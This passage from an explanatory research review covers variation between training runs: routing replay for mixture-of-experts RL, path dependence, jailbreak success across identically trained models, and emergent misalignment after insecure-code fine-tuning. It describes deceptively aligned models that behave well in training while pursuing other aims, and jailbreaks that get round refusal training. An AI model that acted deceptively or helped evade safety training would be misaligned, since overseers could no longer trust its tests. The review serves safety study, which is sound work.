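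Ma and colleagues call this version rollout routing replay. It halved the KL divergence between the two programs, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, and slowed training by 3.45%. The dense model's divergence was 0.00064, so different expert choices explain almost nine tenths of the gap between the two models. That comparison is loose because the MoE model has 30 billion parameters and the dense model has 8 billion, but the drop within the MoE model is direct evidence that different expert choices cause about half of its total mismatch.

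Zheng, Liu and colleagues had earlier used a related form of replay, which computes the ratios after an update using the experts chosen before it. They later replaced it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a training algorithm that needs no replay. The standard algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores each answer relative to the group and computes a separate ratio for every token. GSPO uses one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios.

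For example, expert switches might double the probability of 50 tokens in a good 1,000-token answer and halve that of another 50. With the clipping limits that Zheng, Liu and colleagues used for GRPO, the update drops the first 50 and gives the other 50 half weight. Under GSPO the changes cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1 and every token has the same weight. In their experiments, GRPO needed replay to train the MoE model properly, while GSPO trained it steadily without replay.

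The reason GSPO works is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares training the same kind of model with and without the sequence-level ratio as a weight, keeping the rule that clips whole answers in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping.

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) takes a third approach, giving tokens less weight the more their routing has drifted. Lower limits of 0.5 and 0.8 on the weights worked about equally well, but a limit of 0.2 suppressed too much of the learning signal. Replay has become a standard option in training software such as *Miles v0.1* (2026), which can replay the choice of experts across multi-turn conversations.

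### Unstable training or varied outcomes?

The evidence on routing in RL concerns unstable training. In one comparison by Ma and colleagues, a GRPO run without replay reached a best average score of 48.8% on four mathematics tests before collapsing at step 120. A GSPO run reached a best score of 66.8% and did not collapse. Each result comes from a single run, so the comparison does not measure how much either method varies between seeds. Zheng, Liu and colleagues also report training curves without repeated seeds.

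Instability increases the variance of outcomes only if some seeds collapse and others do not. For example, if one run in ten fell from a score of 60% to 20%, the standard deviation would be 12 points, even if the other nine runs were identical. If every run collapsed at about the same step, the recipe would fail predictably. Verma trained a model of the same type with GRPO for 50 steps without a collapse. This is consistent with the result of Ma and colleagues, whose run failed after more than 100 steps.

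Replay removes the disagreement between the two programs by making training use the same experts that were used to sample each answer. Two runs with replay can still sample different answers and use different experts, so they can develop different policies.

The three runs by Yu and colleagues are the only ones discussed here that repeat RL on an MoE language model. Their scores differed by at most 2 points on either test set, which is good evidence that routing does not have to make RL results erratic. But all three runs started from the same checkpoint, with the same router and experts, so they do not show how much RL results would vary between separately pretrained MoE models.

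## What variation between runs means for predicting AI alignment

Studies of repeated training mostly compare losses and test scores, but alignment researchers want to predict whether a model will pursue the goals its developers intended, including in situations that training did not cover. If repeating the same training procedure could produce a model with different goals, tests on the first model would be a poor guide to the second.

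### High and low path dependence

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger described two kinds of model that training could produce: one that shares the developers' goals, and a deceptively aligned one that behaves well in training only because this helps it reach some other aim later. Both behave the same way during training, so the loss cannot distinguish them. Which one appears depends on the inductive biases of training, which are its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

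When path dependence is high, runs can end in very different models depending on what each learns first, whereas with low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of BERT that generalised differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and RL setups that succeed in some runs and fail in others.

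The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network learns little of use about an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as it would turn up if you picked weights at random and kept only those that perform well. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but stressed that path dependence is a matter of degree.

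Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, work out what each world would mean for alignment:

| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions early in training | Can shape the final model | Have little lasting effect |
| Checks in the middle of training | Are a good guide to the final model | Can become invalid when late training reorganises the model |
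| Differences between laboratories | Small differences in procedure can change alignment | Similar procedures give similar alignment |
| Learning from one model about the next | Requires a nearly identical procedure | Works across similar procedures |

If alignment and capability are closely coupled, a laboratory that damages a model's alignment by copying a training procedure inexactly would also damage the model's capabilities, and would probably notice.

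### Chance and deliberate steering

In the comments on that post, one reader argued that machine-learning results replicate well enough to suggest almost no path dependence. Another replied that replication does not rule out path dependence, because a simple intervention might reliably lead to a different end state even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same one. This reader gave the example of a 500-neuron-wide network on toy data. About 100 steps of training with a penalty on large weights, followed by ordinary training, produced a different classifier from ordinary training alone, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

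The first reader accepted that such steering is probably possible, but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters under the usual randomness. The two therefore disagreed mostly about the term. Steering can work even when randomness hardly affects the result, including at infinite width. In the earlier toy model, u starts at exactly 0 in every infinitely wide network and stays there, so chance has no effect. But every run ends at 1 if a developer moves u to 0.01 at the start, and at −1 if the developer moves it to −0.01.

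### From infinite width to predictable goals

The infinite-width theorems seem to support low path dependence, but each step of the argument needs more than the theorems prove. The argument is that the largest models are very wide, so their random starting weights should average out and every run should learn the same function. Developers could then predict the next model's alignment from the last one's.

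Two wide dense networks learn nearly the same function if they use a suitable scaling, see the same batches in the same order and train for a time that does not grow with width. Developers rarely reuse the same batches when they train a new model, and they usually train larger models for longer. Fehlauer and colleagues found that, late in training, larger models with different seeds become similar faster than smaller ones do, but the models still disagreed on rare words.

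Even if all runs of one training recipe agreed perfectly, that agreement would not extend to similar recipes. A different learning rate, optimizer or dataset gives a different deterministic trajectory, and no theorem here bounds how much the resulting functions differ. In the two-example linear network, reversing the order of two training steps changed the infinite-width function.

Agreement between runs also doesn't show that early training is unimportant. Even if every run takes the same path, that path may still depend on what the network learns first. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one from how well one run predicts another. They leave open whether success at one kind of prediction makes success at the other less likely. A deterministic limit establishes only that one run predicts another.

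Even if training has a unique solution, that solution may be misaligned. Mei and colleagues' equation predicted a failed run as accurately as a successful one. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained to form questions learned the correct rule with most random seeds and a wrong one with others. If greater width made every seed lead to the same rule, that rule could still be the wrong one, so width could make the results of training more repeatable without making alignment more likely.

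### From routing and sampling to unpredictable goals

The opposite argument is that frontier models should vary more in their alignment between runs if they use both top-K routing and RL, which are exceptions to the infinite-width guarantee of a unique solution. Top-K routing with a fixed number of experts stays random at any width, and RL trains on random samples.

Differences in routing between runs of an MoE model are weak evidence that the resulting models differ in values. Two runs can route nearly every token differently and still compute similar functions, and in Xin's layout study a new seed changed an MoE model's predictions about as much as a dense model's. A disposition such as refusing dangerous requests also spans many tokens and prompts, so it could stay stable while individual word choices differ. Nobody has yet measured how much such dispositions vary between runs by repeating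 pretraining and alignment training for both MoE and dense models.

The argument is stronger for RL because, unlike in ordinary pretraining, the model's behaviour influences its own training data by default. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expects most safety-relevant path dependence in future systems to arise from this kind of feedback. However, the toy models of RL show lasting random differences mainly between behaviours that earn equal rewards, so the argument applies mostly where honest and deceptive behaviour earn the same reward.

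Researchers also can't reliably infer how much one measure varies between runs from how much another does. A safety-relevant trait could be as unstable as the accuracy in the Greek fine-tuning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, or as stable as the language of the reasoning, so researchers have to measure its variation directly.

### Repeating pretraining and safety training

The most informative experiment of this kind is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The researchers started with dense 1-billion-parameter models that others had pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three seeds per recipe. They then ran the same safety training twice from each model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

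Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated how often each prompt succeeded, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers. They also counted how often a prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on the other:

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
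|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A model's specific weaknesses therefore depend much more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe. This held for all 25 recipes. Models from different runs still have much in common, partly because nearly all refuse the plainest harmful requests and fail against the strongest attacks.

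The overall success rate of jailbreaks behaves differently from the list of prompts that succeed. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in success rate between models, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%. Even so, when Chang and colleagues ranked two recipes using one model from each, the order disagreed with the ranking from six-model averages 23% of the time.

Further runs allow a rough test of the infinite-width theory. Chang and colleagues pretrained pairs of models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. If these networks were close to a deterministic infinite-width limit, the pairs with the same data order should have agreed almost perfectly. Even repeating a run with the same seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, so rounding differences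 alone were enough to produce most of the variation between runs. At least for this behaviour, width has not averaged out the randomness in models of this size.

The automatic judge that labelled the answers missed many refusals, but two of the researchers labelled answers from four models themselves and found a similar gap between runs. A bigger limitation is that the safety training had no RL stage, only supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferred answers, so the close agreement between models from the same checkpoint may not hold after long RL training.

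### Does fine-tuning depend on the path?

That close agreement is relevant to an older argument in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), which starts from model souping, or averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model. Averaging works only if the copies are connected, meaning that the loss stays low between their weights. Other studies had found that connected copies tend to generalise alike. Fine-tuned copies of BERT were often not connected, while copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, were.

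The post infers that fine-tuning is path-dependent when pretraining stops far from convergence, as it does for large language models that see their data only once. It predicts more consistent results for smaller models that train on more data. Chang and colleagues' models saw about 100 tokens per parameter, so the agreement between their runs fits this prediction and does not refute the argument for larger models. Kwok and colleagues' results count against the argument, because the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable on two tasks.

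Other work finds more variation after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. When the models sampled their answers at random, the combined variation from seeds and sampling was substantial in some cases.

A developer who tests only a checkpoint's current behaviour can also miss the effects of its training history. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), checkpoints with matching scores for refusal, instruction following and capability responded differently to the same further training because the last part of their pretraining data differed.

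The order of training stages may have a similar effect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that swapping the last two stages changed the model 2.5 to 3.2 times as much as changing the seed. This is suggestive at best, because each order was run only once. Test results can also vary for a single model. In the same paper, one checkpoint failed a social-bias test under eight of ten arrangements of the answer options and passed under the other two.

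### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it express harmful views on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Researchers have repeated this kind of harmful fine-tuning unusually often.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, using a ten-point alignment scale. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one:

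| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The split between "one seed" and "both seeds" overstates the difference, because a significance test turns a gradual change into a yes or no. The effect had the same direction in every row. The two consistent cases are both large MoE models, so routing did not prevent a repeatable outcome in those models. However, each model's two seeds started from the same checkpoint.

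Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. But the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so stopping at step 24 would have been too late in the second run.

Developers' deliberate choices can affect alignment more than the random seed does. Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney reported in a 2026 post that the rate of misaligned answers varied sevenfold across four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Muon preserved alignment best and Lion damaged it most. The differences remained when they compared models with equal training loss.

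This is partly because Lion and the more common Adam concentrate the weight changes in a few directions, while Muon spreads them out. Penalizing concentrated changes reduced misalignment with almost no increase in training loss, and eliminated it in models trained with Adam on insecure code. But concentration doesn't fully explain the results, since plain SGD concentrated its changes the most and the same penalty made its results worse.

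Jason and colleagues found that learning rate and batch size affected alignment only through the final loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported a compatible result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules and found no run with clearly better alignment at equal or lower loss. Apparent exceptions shrank as they evaluated more answers. In this setting, alignment at a given loss seems to depend on the optimizer but not on the learning-rate schedule.

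Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, while Jason and colleagues saw no trend with size above 1 billion. They used different measures and training data, so neither result settles how misalignment changes with model size.

Much of the variation is nevertheless predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half.

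Superficial details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model seemed to recover after 40 good examples and then to stay aligned despite further harmful training. But the good answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the lengths matched, further harmful training could make the recovered model misaligned again.

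These results fall between the two extremes of the debate. Runs from the same checkpoint often shift in the same direction, but changing the optimizer or the data format can alter the outcome several-fold. The infinite-width theorems assume a fixed optimizer and data format, so they don't cover those changes.

### Shared errors and independent errors

Low variance between runs makes testing more useful, but it also means that models fail together. Suppose ten laboratories use the same recipe, and each model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If all runs turn out alike, there is a 10% chance that all ten models have the flaw and a 90% chance that none does. If the runs vary independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one model has the flaw, but almost no chance that all ten do.

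Suppose ten training runs each have a 10% chance of producing a flawed model. If all the runs turn out alike, a reliable test of one model shows whether the other nine are flawed. If the runs are independent, each model needs its own test, because even if one passes, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the others is flawed.

When the test is unreliable, it is better for the models to differ. If they are alike and the test misses a flaw in one, it will probably miss the same flaw in the others, and developers will have no sound model to compare them with. Independent models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which can alert developers to a problem the test missed.

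Variation between runs also lets developers train several models and discard those that fail an inspection. As *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* points out, this works only if some models pass. It also can't remove flaws that the inspection misses. If 10% of runs produce flawed models and the inspection catches half of those, about 5% of the models that pass are flawed.

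Actual models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the trait. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the most effective of 91 types of attack was the same for 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but for only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. However, when tested on the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, a model from another run was only about 7% less vulnerable. Testing one model therefore predicts fairly well how vulnerable a model from another run will be to strong attacks, but predicts poorly which type of attack will work best against it.

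Models can also share errors for reasons unrelated to variance in training. Copies of one model have identical weights, and products built by fine-tuning the same checkpoint probably inherit many of its weaknesses. A model from a new pretraining run does not inherit those weights, even if the data stay the same, so Chang and colleagues suggest that it may need its own search for jailbreaks.
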